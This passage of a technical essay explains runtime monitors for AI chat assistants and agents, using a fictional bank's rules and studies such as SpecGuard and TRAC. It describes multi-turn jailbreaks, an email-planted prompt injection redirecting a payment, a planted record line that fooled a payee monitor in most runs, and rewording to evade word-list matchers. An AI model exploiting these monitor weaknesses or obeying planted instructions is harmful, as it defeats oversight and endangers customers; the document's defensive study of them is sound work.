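The same method works for every formula built from past-time operators. Havelund and Roşu (2002), in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, describe an algorithm that turns such a formula into a monitoring program. They developed it at NASA for PathExplorer, a software testing tool. The generated program evaluates the smallest parts of the formula first and works up to the whole. It keeps two bits for each part, one for its current value and one for its value a step earlier. The formula inside R1's "always" has six parts and so needs twelve bits, although only the bit for "since" affects the next step. The work per event depends on the size of the formula, not the length of the chat.

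If the bank records one event per turn, a single event can contain both an identity check and a logout. Under the recursion, "since" then counts the customer as verified, even if she logged out after the check, so the next turn could reveal her balance to someone else. Havelund and Roşu define an interval operator that counts her as unverified instead. With it, a customer who logs out and straight back in within one turn has to verify again. This error is safer, but the bank can avoid both errors only by recording finer events.

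### A small automaton for the deadline

R6 allows three replies in which to give a reference number, so one bit of memory is not enough. The monitor must count the replies sent since the oldest open complaint. Bollig models a monitor as a Moore machine, which is a finite set of states, each with a verdict, and a rule for moving to the next state at each event. If one reference number answers all open complaints, the machine for R6 has four live states and a violation state.

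| Current state | Customer complains | Reply without a number | Reply with a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| No open complaint | Open, no replies | No change | No change |
| Open, no replies | No change | Open, one reply | No open complaint |
| Open, one reply | No change | Open, two replies | No open complaint |
| Open, two replies | No change | Violated | No open complaint |
| Violated | No change | No change | No change |

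The verdict in each live state is "undecided". All other events leave the state unchanged. The trace has to mark which events are replies, and the propositions listed so far do not do this. In the example chat, the complaint at position 6 starts the count, and the replies at positions 7 and 9 use two of the three chances. The number at position 11 then closes the complaint.

If a second complaint arrives while another is open, the state does not change. The older complaint has the earlier deadline, so any number that arrives by then also meets the newer complaint's deadline.

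This shortcut fails if each complaint needs its own number. If the customer can make at most one complaint per turn, there can be up to one open complaint at each of zero, one and two replies. These can occur in any combination, so the monitor needs eight live states instead of four. If the customer can make any number of complaints in one message, no finite machine is enough, because the monitor has to store every open complaint.

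R5 has no deadline, and its machine is even simpler than R1's. Bollig proves that one can construct a monitor for every formula in his logic, even those that are not monitorable. For R5, a single state with the verdict "undecided" is enough. The provisional verdict is more useful and needs one bit of memory to record whether a complaint is open.

### Rewriting the rule as the chat goes on

An automaton has to be built before the chat starts. Alamdari and colleagues instead use formula progression, which keeps the rule itself as the record and rewrites it after each event into what the rest of the chat still has to satisfy.

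- A proposition becomes "true" if it holds now and "false" otherwise.
- "Next *p*" becomes *p*.
- "Always *p*" becomes "what remains of *p*, and always *p*".
- "Eventually *p*" becomes "what remains of *p*, or eventually *p*".
- "*p* until *q*" becomes "what remains of *q*, or else what remains of *p* together with *p* until *q*".

The program leaves "and", "or" and "not" in place and simplifies the result. The chat has violated the rule if the remaining formula, called the residue, is "false", and has satisfied it if the residue is "true".

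R5 starts as *always (complaint → eventually reference)*. The first five events of the example contain no complaint, so the implication is true each time and the formula stays the same. At position 6 the complaint leaves an obligation behind, and the residue becomes

*eventually reference, and always (complaint → eventually reference)*.

The next four events contain no reference number, so this residue doesn't change. The reference number at position 11 makes "eventually reference" true, which leaves the original formula. Another complaint would produce the longer residue again. After simplification, R5 has only these two residues. Neither is "false" or "true", so its monitor never reaches a final verdict.

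The simplification also saves memory. Without it, every complaint would add another copy of "eventually reference" to the residue. If each complaint needs its own number, the copies are separate obligations, so the residue grows with the number of open complaints.

Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression to automata for practical reasons. Their monitor can report which rule a chat has broken, and the bank can add or remove a rule without rebuilding anything. People can also read the residue. The program saves the event whenever the residue changes, so in the example the log for R5 would have two entries, the complaint at position 6 and the reference number at position 11.

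They prove that progression is sound if the labeler is perfect. But progression can miss a verdict. An example is the conflict between R3 and the rule that the assistant must read the phone number back for confirmation. After the customer withdraws consent, the residue contains

*always not mention phone, and eventually mention phone*.

No continuation can satisfy both halves, but the monitor applies its rewriting rules to each half separately and never checks the halves against each other. As long as the assistant does not mention the number, each new event leaves the same residue, and the monitor keeps returning "undecided".

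To catch this, the monitor has to test after each event whether any trace satisfies the residue. If none does, the verdict is "violated". If none satisfies the residue's negation, the verdict is "satisfied". In the worst case, the running time of known algorithms for this test grows exponentially with the length of the formula. Automata avoid this delay during the chat because engineers do the work beforehand, marking as "violated" every state from which no continuation can satisfy the rule.

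Andreas Bauer and Yliès Falcone, whom Alamdari and colleagues cite, argue that such cases rarely occur in real specifications. That is plausible when one careful author writes a single rule, but less reassuring when a bank's privacy team writes R3 and its service team writes the confirmation rule.

A monitor that has reached a final verdict, such as "violated", has nothing more to report, so one variant by Alamdari and colleagues starts again with the original formula after each final verdict. This works for R2, but for R3 it loses the record of the withdrawal. After the assistant mentions the phone number once, the monitor returns to *always (withdraw phone → always not mention phone)*, and it misses a second mention because no new withdrawal precedes it. The bank can avoid this by writing R3 about the past, as *always (mention phone → not once withdraw phone)*. The bit for "once withdraw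 phone" stays true after a violation, so the monitor catches every further mention.

### Totals and open-ended data

R4 limits the refunds promised in a session to 200 euros. The monitor keeps a running total, which is 120 after position 7 and 180 after position 11. If all promises are in whole euros, the total has 201 permitted values and fits into eight bits. An automaton with 201 live states would do the same job, but a counter is simpler to specify. A gate must add an amount to the total only after it has released the reply. Otherwise a blocked promise would count towards the limit even though the customer never received it.

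A monitor can easily add up amounts, but rules about numbers are harder to check in general. *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (2022) combines temporal operators with linear arithmetic, including comparisons between values at different positions. Monitoring such rules is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm gives the right verdict for all of them, although the paper identifies classes of rules for which such an algorithm exists. The difficulty is that a final verdict must hold for every possible continuation, and arithmetic can make those continuations too complicated to analyse. R4 avoids this because promised amounts are never negative, so a total above 200 stays above 200.

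R3 takes more memory than R4. For a fixed list of ten data items, ten bits are enough, one for each item. (An automaton would need 1,024 live states, one for each combination.) But a customer may withdraw consent for something that is on no list, such as the name of her employer. First-order temporal logic handles this with variables and the phrase "for every". R3 becomes

*always, for every item d: mention(d) → not once withdraw(d)*.

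The monitor now stores a set of withdrawn items and looks up every item that a reply mentions. The set grows with the number of different items withdrawn, not the number of messages. Since R3 runs across all of a customer's sessions, the monitor never removes an item from the set.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* applies rules of this kind to recorded agent runs. One rule requires an earlier approval for every destructive action. In one recording, an agent searches a database, reads an entry, obtains confirmation for a deletion and deletes the entry. The monitor receives only two events, an approval and a destructive action, both marked with the number of the recording. It raises no alarm because the approval came first. The events do not name the object, so an approval to delete one entry would also cover the deletion of another. Preventing this requires events that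 name the object and a monitor that stores the set of approved objects.

The study's main monitor is MonPoly, which supports metric first-order temporal logic. "Metric" means that rules can include time limits, such as consent expiring after 24 hours. DejaVu, another monitor, handles data but needs its timed extension to handle time limits. VeriMon is a version of MonPoly's core with a machine-checked proof of correctness. On 483 recorded attack chains from the STAC benchmark, all three flagged the same 347, so the choice of monitor made no difference for rules that all three can express.

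A monitor's memory is useful only if the recordings include the events it needs to remember. On runs from AgentDojo, another benchmark, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. These recordings contain no approvals, so "once approved" was always false and the monitor flagged every risky action. A list of forbidden keywords would have produced the same results.

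Time limits can reduce the memory a monitor needs. If consent expires after 24 hours, the monitor stores only the latest time of consent for each item and deletes it after 24 hours. A rule against a third failed passcode within an hour needs only the times of the last two failures. The set of stored items may still become large in a busy system, because its size depends on how many different items appear within the time limit. Without a time limit, the monitor has to keep every item for as long as the rule applies.

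### A judge that sees only the last few turns

Many developers would rather have a second language model judge each reply than write formulas. To save money, they may give it only the last *k* turns, including the reply under review. No model, however capable, can reliably check R1 from those turns alone.

In one chat, the customer verifies her identity, talks about mortgages for *k* − 1 turns and then receives her balance. In another, she never verifies her identity, but the last *k* turns are identical. The judge sees the same text in both cases, so it must either allow both replies and miss the breach in the second chat, or block both and raise a false alarm in the first. A larger *k* doesn't solve this, because the same problem arises if the customer talks about mortgages for longer.

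A cautious judge could treat a check outside the window as expired. That prevents the breach but enforces a different rule, under which customers must verify again every few turns. Some banks may want such a rule anyway, but they should choose the limit for security reasons, not because a longer prompt costs more.

*Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) gives a general theory of monitors with limited information. An abstraction maps each history to the record that the monitor keeps. If two histories have the same record, they must still have the same record after any one event is added to both. A monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy allows the same next events after all histories with the same record. A window of the last *k* turns is an abstraction, since the next window depends only on the current one and the new turn. The mortgage example shows that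 R1 fails the condition for enforcement for every such window.

Fong's main example is a monitor that stores which events have occurred but not their order. It can enforce the Chinese Wall policy, which bars consultants from advising a company after seeing a competitor's secrets. It can also enforce R3, because a withdrawal counts no matter when it happened. It cannot enforce R1, because "verified, then logged out" and "logged out, then verified" produce the same set of events, but R1 allows a balance only after the second. It cannot enforce R4 either, because two promises of 120 euros produce the same set as one.

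In Fong's "forgetful" variant, an event can erase others from the set. If a logout erases "verified", the set contains "verified" exactly when *S* is true, and the monitor can enforce R1. Here, deleting information lets the monitor enforce more. Fong also proves that there are policies no forgetful monitor of this kind can enforce, and warns that such results depend on what counts as an event. If every event carries its position number, even a plain set records the order.

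The table compares the two approaches. It assumes that each turn contains one reply.

| Rule | What a monitor stores between events | Window of whole turns that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| R2 | Nothing | 1 |
| R1 | One bit: is there a valid identity check? | None |
| R5 with a closing event | One bit: is a complaint open? | None |
| R7 with a closing event | One bit: has the assistant said that it is an AI? | None |
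| R6, if one number answers all open complaints | One of four states | 3 |
| R4, in whole euros | A total from 0 to 200 | None |
| R3 | The set of withdrawn items | None |

A window is enough to check R6 because a violation always consists of a complaint and three consecutive replies without a number. The other rules in the table, apart from R2, can depend on events from arbitrarily long ago, though most of them need very little memory. Giving the judge the entire transcript provides all the information it needs, but Alamdari and colleagues found that models judge rules about order less accurately as the relevant events get further apart. Ordinary code can maintain the bit for R1 more reliably and with less computation.

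### Replies that rest on a withdrawn premise

Sometimes the memory has to include reasons as well as events. Suppose the customer says the bank charged her a fee twice, and the assistant concludes that the bank owes her 120 euros. She then finds out that the second charge was for her daughter's account. If the assistant next writes that the 120 euros will arrive on Friday, it breaks none of the rules R1 to R7, even though its reply relies on a premise now known to be false.

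*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a verifier for this problem. The verifier keeps a dependency map, which records every claim, the claims that support it and whether it still stands. A language model called the Interpreter translates each message into one or more of eight operations, and ordinary code applies them to the map. The examples below are from the imaginary bank.

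| Operation | Effect on the map | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Adds a claim that rests on no other claim | "You charged the fee twice." |
| Hypothesize | Adds a claim and links it to its supports | "Then we probably owe you 120 euros." |
| Support | Links further evidence to a claim | "The statement shows two charges." |
| Undermine | Records evidence against a claim and marks it as weakened | "The charges have different account numbers." |
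| Revise | Marks a claim as abandoned | "I was wrong, the second charge was my daughter's." |
| Expand-awareness | Adds a topic that had not come up before | "There is also a joint account." |
| Resolve | Marks a claim as settled, if it is in good standing and nothing counts against it | "Confirmed, both charges were correct." |
| Question | Adds an open question without changing any claim | "Why do I pay this fee at all?" |

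To check a reply, the verifier starts at the claim the reply makes and follows the links to its supports, then to their supports, and so on. The reply passes only if every claim along the way is active or resolved. In the example, the promise of money on Friday depends on the debt of 120 euros, which is still marked as active. The debt depends on the duplicate charge, which the customer has abandoned, so the reply fails. The check visits each claim and link at most once, so its running time is linear in the size of the map. It doesn't need to call a language model.

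He and colleagues also run the search in reverse to find everything that depends on a withdrawn claim. They tested this on 64 scenarios with known dependencies. Looking only one link away gave the complete answer in 13 scenarios, and following all links gave it in all 64. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when it saw only the relevant chain, and 61 when it saw a 51,000-token record. The map's advantage here is mostly speed and predictability. A reverse search took less than half a microsecond, even after 2,000 turns.

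The larger experiments instead measured whether the map helps a model answer questions about changing information. ReviseQA contains 930 logic problems whose premises change seven times. GPT-4o alone answered correctly after all seven changes in 16.1% of the problems. It reached 24.2% with retrieval, which searches the conversation for relevant passages, and 34.8% with the map. A second benchmark presents a stream of facts in which later facts replace many earlier ones. On questions that require combining several facts, five models scored 4% to 13% with retrieval and 64% to 74% with the map. Retrieval tends to return old and new facts together, whereas the map supplies only current ones.

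A third benchmark uses ordinary long conversations, and the gain was smaller. When a relevant premise had been revised during the conversation, the average score rose from 0.202 with retrieval to 0.249 with the map. When all premises still held, there was no significant difference. This pattern fits the verifier's purpose. But none of these experiments measured how often the verifier stops a bad reply or blocks a good one, which the bank would want to know before using it as a gate.

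The design would probably block some good replies. Every linked support has to remain valid, so additional evidence can make a claim more fragile. If a bank statement and the customer's memory both support a refund, and she then says her memory was wrong, the refund fails the check even though the statement is still valid. The design could also allow some bad replies. When someone states a new value without explicitly rejecting the old one, the Interpreter is supposed to record another observation, so a customer who simply gives a new address would leave both addresses active.

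He and colleagues prove that the check is exact for the map it receives, but the map depends on the Interpreter. On ReviseQA, the Interpreter recognised 4,355 of 4,361 relevant removals. Free conversation was harder. In a scripted discussion among three engineers, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, identified exactly the right operations in 63% of turns. At the four turns that changed the status of a claim or introduced a new topic, its rate fell to 30%, compared with 50% for GPT-4o.

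## Turning messages into facts a monitor can check

The labeler attaches the proposition "balance" to the sentence "You have 412 euros left," and the monitor for R1 reads only the proposition. If two chats receive the same propositions in the same order, each temporal rule gives both the same verdict, however much their texts differ. The choice of propositions therefore limits what the rules can express.

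The bank could define a proposition "unauthorised balance", which holds whenever a reply states a balance to someone without a valid identity check. R1 would then become *always not unauthorised balance*. This formula is correct but useless, because the labeler now has to find the identity check and confirm that no logout followed it. If the labeler is a language model, the bank is again asking a judge whether the assistant broke the rule, and the formula adds nothing to the judge's answer.

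The bank could also make the opposite mistake and record only the wording. If a proposition holds whenever a reply contains the word "balance", the monitor will miss "You have 412 euros left" and raise a false alarm on "I can't tell you your balance until you log in", which is what the assistant should write.

Matching on wording has caused errors in practice. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* used a program that recognised approvals by searching tool names for fragments of words. The fragment "ack" was meant to match tools that acknowledge something, but it also matched "slack", so adding a user to the messaging service Slack, or removing one, counted as an approval. Each of the 595 such calls silenced the monitor for the rest of the run in which it occurred. The formulas were correct, and after the researchers fixed this matching error and a similar one, the share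 of successful attacks that the monitor flagged in the Slack tasks rose from 40.3% to 63.9%.

Li and colleagues warn against both mistakes in their work on SpecGuard. They admit a proposition only if it meets four conditions:

- The labeler can decide it from the conversation so far.
- It describes an observation, not a verdict.
- It separates at least one pair of similar conversations that differ in safety.
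- More than one rule can use it, and the text that supports it stays on record.

"Verified" does well on this test because the bank could use it again in other rules, such as one about address changes. "Unauthorised balance" fails because it is already a judgement that a rule was broken.

### SpecGuard's fifteen facts and ten rules

SpecGuard is meant to detect multi-turn jailbreaks, in which a user spreads a forbidden request over several harmless-looking messages. Li and colleagues use separate propositions for the user's objective, the request for instructions, the substance of the reply, its procedural detail and any effective refusal, rather than a single proposition for "the assistant gave harmful help". The trace then shows whether the assistant refused a request, answered it with general safety information or fulfilled it. Of the fifteen propositions, six are about the user's message,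 seven about the reply and two about the earlier conversation.

The labeler is ordinary code and works in four steps.

1. Fifty-two text matchers search the message and the reply for things like numbered steps, quantities with units, refusals and requests to continue. Each match keeps a record of the words that triggered it.
2. Six more matchers link the request to earlier ones. "Go on" becomes a request for something specific only if the history contains an active objective of the same kind.
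3. Fixed conditions decide which combinations count as facts. For example, detailed help requires a subject and a procedure close together, a specific parameter or piece of code, and no effective refusal.
4. A fixed table translates these facts into the fifteen propositions and drops any item whose name amounts to a verdict, such as "response unsafe".

Each of the ten rules describes a forbidden pattern, so the monitor raises an alarm when the formula becomes true. Four rules look at a single turn and six look at two adjacent turns. All of them require substantive content from the assistant, so a user cannot trigger an alarm just by asking. One of the rules is

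*eventually (harmful objective, and next (continuation and detailed help))*.

A single-turn rule compiles into an automaton with two states, "searching" and "matched". The rule above needs a third state, "waiting". Suppose a user asks the bank's assistant how to get into his ex-wife's account, and the assistant refuses. He has stated a harmful objective, so the automaton moves from "searching" to "waiting". If he then writes "go on" and the candidate reply explains how to get in, the automaton moves to "matched" and stays there. If he repeats his objective without getting help, it stays in "waiting", and the new turn becomes the starting point. Any other turn sends it back to "searching".

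After a single turn about mortgage rates, this rule would therefore no longer track the objective. Other rules use the two history propositions to cover such gaps.

SpecGuard holds back each candidate reply while it runs the automata on a provisional copy of their states, and it saves the new states only if it releases the reply. If it withholds the reply, it reports the rule, the turns involved and the words each proposition was based on, which helps a reviewer tell a bad rule from a bad label. The whole process takes about 14 milliseconds per turn on an ordinary processor.

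### How much the temporal rules contribute

Li and colleagues tested SpecGuard on 10,075 dialogues from three collections. They compared it with four guard models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe text. The main measure is F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of bad dialogues that raise an alarm).

| Collection | Dialogues | F1, best guard model | F1, four single-turn rules | F1, all ten rules | Recall, all ten rules | Negative dialogues flagged, all ten rules |
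|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 3,602 | 0.759 | 0.975 | 0.981 | 98.4% | 2.8% |
| SafeDialBench, English | 3,639 | 0.652 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 96.9% | 10.7% |
| SafeMTData, English | 2,834 | 0.717 | 0.877 | 0.939 | 90.7% | 3.6% |

SpecGuard finds far more of the bad dialogues, but it also raises more false alarms on the English part of SafeDialBench, where no guard model flagged more than 1.8% of the negative dialogues. SafeMTData labels every attack as positive, even if the assistant's last reply is a refusal, so an alarm there can count as correct when the assistant did nothing wrong.

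The comparison with the guard models is not a fair test of temporal logic, because they judged each turn in isolation while SpecGuard had access to the history. A dialogue counted as flagged if any turn was flagged. The gap may largely reflect the guard models' lack of context, and a guard model that reads the whole conversation would have been a better baseline. Li and colleagues also quote published results for SafeDream, which carries a learned safety estimate from turn to turn. Its F1 is 0.901 on SafeDialBench and 0.904 on SafeMTData, against 0.962 and 0.939 for SpecGuard. The test protocols differ, but a detector with memory seems to come much closer to SpecGuard than the guard models do.

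The ablation, which switches off some of the rules but leaves the traces unchanged, is more informative. Adding the six cross-turn rules to the four single-turn ones is worthwhile, because it catches 25, 172 and 184 more bad dialogues in the three collections and raises only 1, 14 and 5 more false alarms. But the single-turn rules alone already beat the best guard model by at least 0.16 on every collection, so most of the advantage comes from the propositions and how the single-turn rules combine them.

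The single-turn rules also use memory. One of them requires an active harmful context, which is a history proposition, and the fact for detailed help can depend on a request that the labeler has linked to an earlier turn. The ablation therefore measures what the operator "next" adds to traces that already contain memory. Measuring the value of memory itself would also require switching off the history propositions and the links.

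SpecGuard relies on the labeler for all long-range memory, because no rule spans more than two adjacent turns. An objective from turn 1 can matter in turn 9 only if the labeler still labels it as active, and no formula specifies when it stops being active. Li and colleagues prove that each automaton accepts exactly the traces that satisfy its formula, but they take the finished trace as given.

The bank could build R1 the same way. If the labeler supplies a proposition "session verified", the rule becomes *always (balance → session verified)* and no longer needs "since". This is sensible if the proposition comes from the login system, where exact code maintains it. But if a text matcher has to infer it from the chat, the hardest part of R1 moves into the matcher, where nobody can check it against a formula.

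SpecGuard still partly makes the two mistakes it was designed to avoid. The definition of the neutral-sounding "procedural detail" includes "concrete harmful detail", and one of the raw facts that activate it is called "harmful action details delivered". Li and colleagues inserted the excluded verdict-like items into 5,000 random traces, and no decision changed. This confirms that the filter removes the names on its list, but a verdict under another name would still get through. Some judgement is probably unavoidable, since "the user pursues a harmful objective" is hardly a plain observation. A more realistic standard might be that a person can check each proposition without knowing the final verdict.

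Paraphrase also remains a problem for the matchers, which rely on word lists and patterns in Chinese and English. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who adapts to the conversation, but they tested fixed dialogues and did not try rewording attacks to get around the lists. The high recall therefore shows how well the patterns fit these collections, but is little evidence of how well they would work against an attacker who knows them. For the bank, patterns suit R2 because card numbers have a fixed format, but they are a poor way to recognise complaints, which customers can word in many ways.

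Withheld replies create another difficulty. When SpecGuard withholds a reply, it leaves the saved trace unchanged. This is right for the reply, which the user never saw. But each position in the trace covers a whole turn, so SpecGuard also fails to save the facts about the user's message.

Suppose a customer withdraws consent for her phone number, and the candidate reply contains a full card number. The gate withholds the reply because of R2. If it drops the whole turn, it also loses the record of the withdrawal, and the assistant can later mention the phone number without R3 raising an alarm. SpecGuard leaves the handling of withheld replies to whoever deploys it. They can avoid this loss by saving the facts about the customer's message as soon as it arrives, and later adding the facts about whatever reply they send. This is easy if messages and replies have separate positions, as in the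 bank's trace.

### Letting a model label and a program keep the order

A language model handles paraphrase much better than a word list does, so Alamdari and colleagues use one as the labeler but leave all reasoning about order to a program. In their method, TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), the model only labels which propositions hold at each step. Formula progression, the rewriting method described earlier, then turns those labels into verdicts.

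TRAC's soundness theorem assumes a labeler that never reports a false proposition and never misses a relevant true one. Under that assumption, no continuation of the conversation can overturn a final verdict.

The proof uses the fact that a trace satisfies a formula at position *i* exactly when it satisfies the rewritten formula at position *i* + 1. Applying this at every event so far shows that the whole conversation obeys the original rule exactly when the rest of it satisfies the residue. No trace satisfies "false" and every trace satisfies "true", so the two final verdicts are correct.

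This argument fails at any step where the label is wrong. If the customer's passcode is wrong but the labeler outputs "verified", TRAC will track an identity check that never took place, and R1 will allow the balance to be disclosed.

To see how the method does with imperfect labels, Alamdari and colleagues let language models act as agents in three text environments. The first is a logistics puzzle with a truck, twenty packages and 27 rules, such as delivering package 2 before package 1. The others are a cooking game with four rules and a simulated science lab with five. The agents knew the rules but sometimes broke them. The researchers then compared four ways of finding the violations in the logs:

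- A language-model judge reads the log and the rules in plain English.
- The judge also gets examples of obeying and breaking each rule.
- The judge gets those examples and a correct list of the propositions that hold at each step.
- TRAC checks the rules as formulas, with a language model as the labeler.

TRAC had the highest F1 in all three environments. Even small models used as labelers did better than the largest models used as judges. Giving the judges correct propositions did not reliably improve their scores, which suggests that their errors came from misjudging the order of events and not just from failing to recognise the events.

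The labelers' accuracy was 98% to 99% in the science lab and 87% to 99% in the cooking game, but only 77% to 79% in the logistics puzzle. There, Gemini 2.5 Pro was barely more accurate than a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. This may be because many rules depend on which areas of the truck are free, which the text of a single action doesn't reveal. If so, a record of the truck's state would improve accuracy, but a bigger labeler wouldn't help much.

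The experiment favors TRAC because the ground truth came from the same algorithm, run with perfect labels, so TRAC could lose points only through labeling errors. If a formula failed to capture what its English rule meant, TRAC and the answer key would share the mistake, and a judge that read the English correctly would lose points. A judge can also lose points over timing. One cooking rule forbids taking the knife unless the agent uses it within four steps, and the violation counts at the fourth step, not when the agent takes the knife. The instructions are explicit about this, but a judge that reports the right violation at the wrong step is still marked wrong. The experiment therefore shows that a model can supply labels good enough for the algorithm, but it is weaker evidence that TRAC's verdicts match what the rule writers wanted.

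The controlled tests avoid most of this problem. Alamdari and colleagues generated lists of random observations, such as a red oval next to a deer, and asked models whether each list satisfied a rule. Half the lists did. The simple rule required one event and, later, another. The complex rule allowed sixteen sequences of events, arranged as a branching tree.

In one test, the distance between the relevant events grew from 1 to 1,000 steps. With the simple rule, small models began to lose accuracy at about ten steps and eventually fell close to chance, while the strongest models stayed accurate. With the complex rule, the strongest models lost accuracy too. In another test, the models had to check up to twenty rules at once. The small models became less accurate on simple rules, and the strongest models did so on complex rules. Adding more facts to each step had a similar effect. Wording the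 rule more precisely, or adding its formula, did not reliably help.

In the distance test, larger gaps required longer lists, so some of the decline may come from length rather than distance. The test with several rules avoids this problem because it kept length fixed within each level of difficulty. The models also date from 2024 and 2025 and had to answer without tools, so newer ones may well cope with longer lists. A judge allowed to write and run a small program to check the order would probably do much better, but it would then be building its own monitor. A judge's performance also depends heavily on the model. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues tested 22 language models as monitors of misbehaviour and found substantial differences.

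Other systems divide the work in the same way. *SoK* describes TemporalGuard, which turns chat messages into propositions and checks them against rules about the past. *LogiDebrief* combines a language model with temporal logic to check whether 9-1-1 call-takers followed the required procedure. Its task is quite close to the bank's problem, because the questions a call-taker must ask depend on what the caller has reported.

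### What the trace has to record

Even a perfect labeler cannot report a fact that nobody recorded. In the replay study with the Slack error, *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, the general rules flagged every risky action in AgentDojo because those recordings contain no approvals. Every AgentDojo run has just one user message, at the start, so the user never gets a chance to approve anything the agent proposes. The STAC attack chains have several user turns, but only 3 of 483 contain an approval before the harmful step. Approvals can appear in agent logs if the conversation gives the user a chance to approve actions. In τ-bench, a collection of customer-service tasks in which the agent must ask before it changes anything, 52.5% of 1,980 recordings contain explicit permission before the change.

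The study also shows what a monitor gains from richer records. In one pair of banking runs, the agent makes the same three calls: it reads an inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run, it pays a supplier whose account number appears in the transaction history. In the attacked run, the account number comes from an instruction that an attacker planted in an email. A rule that sees only the type of action cannot tell these runs apart. If the trace includes the payee, the bank can write

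*always, for every payee p: transfer(p) → once known(p)*,

where "known" means that the payee appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in the account data.

This rule flags fewer harmless runs than a rule against all unapproved transfers, but it misses some attacks and gives the attacker a new target. The researchers added one line to each flagged run, presenting the attacker's account as an ordinary entry in the account data. The monitor then accepted the payee in 94% of those runs.

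They fixed this by counting a payee as known only if it appears in the result of a lookup that the agent itself made. The planted line did not come from such a lookup, so it no longer has any effect. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still get around the check.

The table shows the results for the banking tasks. Each row adds something to what the trace records.

| The trace records | Rule the monitor can check | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Flags lost to one planted line |
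|---|---|---|---|---|
| The type of action | No transfer without an approval | 79.2% | 44.0% | Not applicable |
| The payee | No transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% | 94% |
| Which lookup returned the payee | The same, but only the agent's own lookups count | 70.0% | 24.0% | 0% |
| Approvals | No transfer without an approval for that payee and amount | Not testable | Not testable | Not testable |
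| Times and changes of state | Rules with time limits | Not testable | Not testable | Not testable |

The percentages for harmless runs come from only 25 runs, of which the monitor flagged 11 with the broader rule and 6 with the payee rule. When recordings of other models are included, the payee rule removed 75 false alarms from 700 harmless banking runs. It could not add any, because it flags only transfers that the broader rule also flags.

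The two versions of "known" perform identically until someone attacks the record, so a bank that tests its monitor only on ordinary chats would have no reason to prefer the safer one. For R1, the same weakness would let a customer type "Identity check passed" and have the labeler accept it as "verified". "Verified" should come only from the login system's answer to a request from the bank's own software.

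The study proposes that every event record twelve things: the time, the actor, the tool, the action, the object, the recipient, the source of the information, an approval number, a session number, the state before and after, and how far the source can be trusted. Software can easily record these when it calls a tool, and most of the bank's rules would benefit. For example, the session number marks where a session begins for R1, and the time lets a timer check deadlines measured in minutes.

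But these fields describe actions, and many of the bank's rules are about what people write. The researchers also ran their general rules on R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records in which most of the harm is in the text itself, such as leaked private details or dangerous advice. The rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, so they barely distinguished the two. Log fields don't record that "I've been waiting since Tuesday and nobody has called" is a complaint, so the bank needs a labeler that reads the message, and that labeler will sometimes be wrong.

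## What is guaranteed when the labeler makes mistakes

Suppose the customer in the example chat logs out at position 12 and the labeler misses the logout. The monitor's bit for R1 stays true, so the gate releases the balance at position 14 to whoever is now using the open chat window. The guarantee fails because it depends on correct labels, as TRAC's soundness theorem does.

The damage from one wrong label depends on what the rule stores from earlier turns. R2 stores nothing and checks each reply separately, so a miss lets one card number out and a false alarm blocks one harmless reply. R1 stores whether the customer has been verified, so an error affects later replies too. A false "verified" opens the balance to anyone for the rest of the session, unless the labeler recognises a logout. A missed "verified" locks out a legitimate customer until she passes another check.

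| Rule and fact | If the labeler misses it | If the labeler reports it falsely | How long the error lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2, card number | One card number goes out | The gate blocks one harmless reply | One reply |
| R1, verified | The customer cannot get her balance | Anyone at the window can get the balance | Until the next check or logout that the labeler recognises |
| R1, logout | The next person at the window can get the balance | The customer has to verify again | The same |
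| R4, promised refund | The total is too low, so the assistant can promise too much | The total is too high, so the gate blocks permitted promises | Until the session ends |
| R6, complaint | No deadline starts | The monitor demands a number that nobody needs | Until the next reference number |
| R3, withdrawal of consent | The assistant keeps mentioning the item | The assistant can never mention the item again | A miss lasts until the customer repeats herself, a false report forever |

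Even within one rule, which error is worse depends on the label. The gate for R1 can release a forbidden balance only if the labeler falsely reports "verified", misses a logout or misses the balance itself. If the labeler never makes these three errors, the bit is never true when it should be false, and no violation gets through, however often the labeler makes the opposite errors. The bank should therefore tune the labeler to avoid false reports of "verified" and to avoid missing "logout" and "balance".

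### Verdicts that survive a faulty record

Engineers who monitor spacecraft from the ground have a similar problem, because messages can arrive late, out of order or not at all. Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister (2021), in *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?*, work out which of a monitor's verdicts engineers can still trust. They call a verdict trustworthy if, whenever the monitor reaches it on the received trace, it would also have reached it on the original trace.

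The analysis covers four faults: an event disappears, an event appears twice, two neighbouring events swap places, or one event turns into another. The last fault includes a labeler's misses and false alarms, because the event keeps its position but carries the wrong propositions. An event disappears when the bank's software fails to record it.

If events can disappear, a "violated" verdict is trustworthy exactly when adding events to a violating trace can never repair it. This holds for R2, because no missing event could undo a recorded card number. It fails for R1, because the missing event may be the identity check that made the balance legitimate. R7 is the mirror image of R2, because a recorded disclosure proves that a disclosure occurred. The absence of an alarm is never trustworthy for these rules, since the lost event may have been the violation. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite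 State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) likewise warns that a monitor that treats an incomplete stream as complete may miss violations or report false ones.

The table applies these definitions to the bank's rules. It omits R5, which never gets a final verdict anyway.

| Rule | Final verdict to trust if events disappear | If events appear twice | If neighbours swap places | If labels are wrong |
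|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | None | Violated | None | None |
| R2 | Violated | Violated | Violated | None |
| R3 | Violated | Violated | None | None |
| R4 | Violated | None | Violated | None |
| R6 | None | None | None | None |
| R7 | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied | None |

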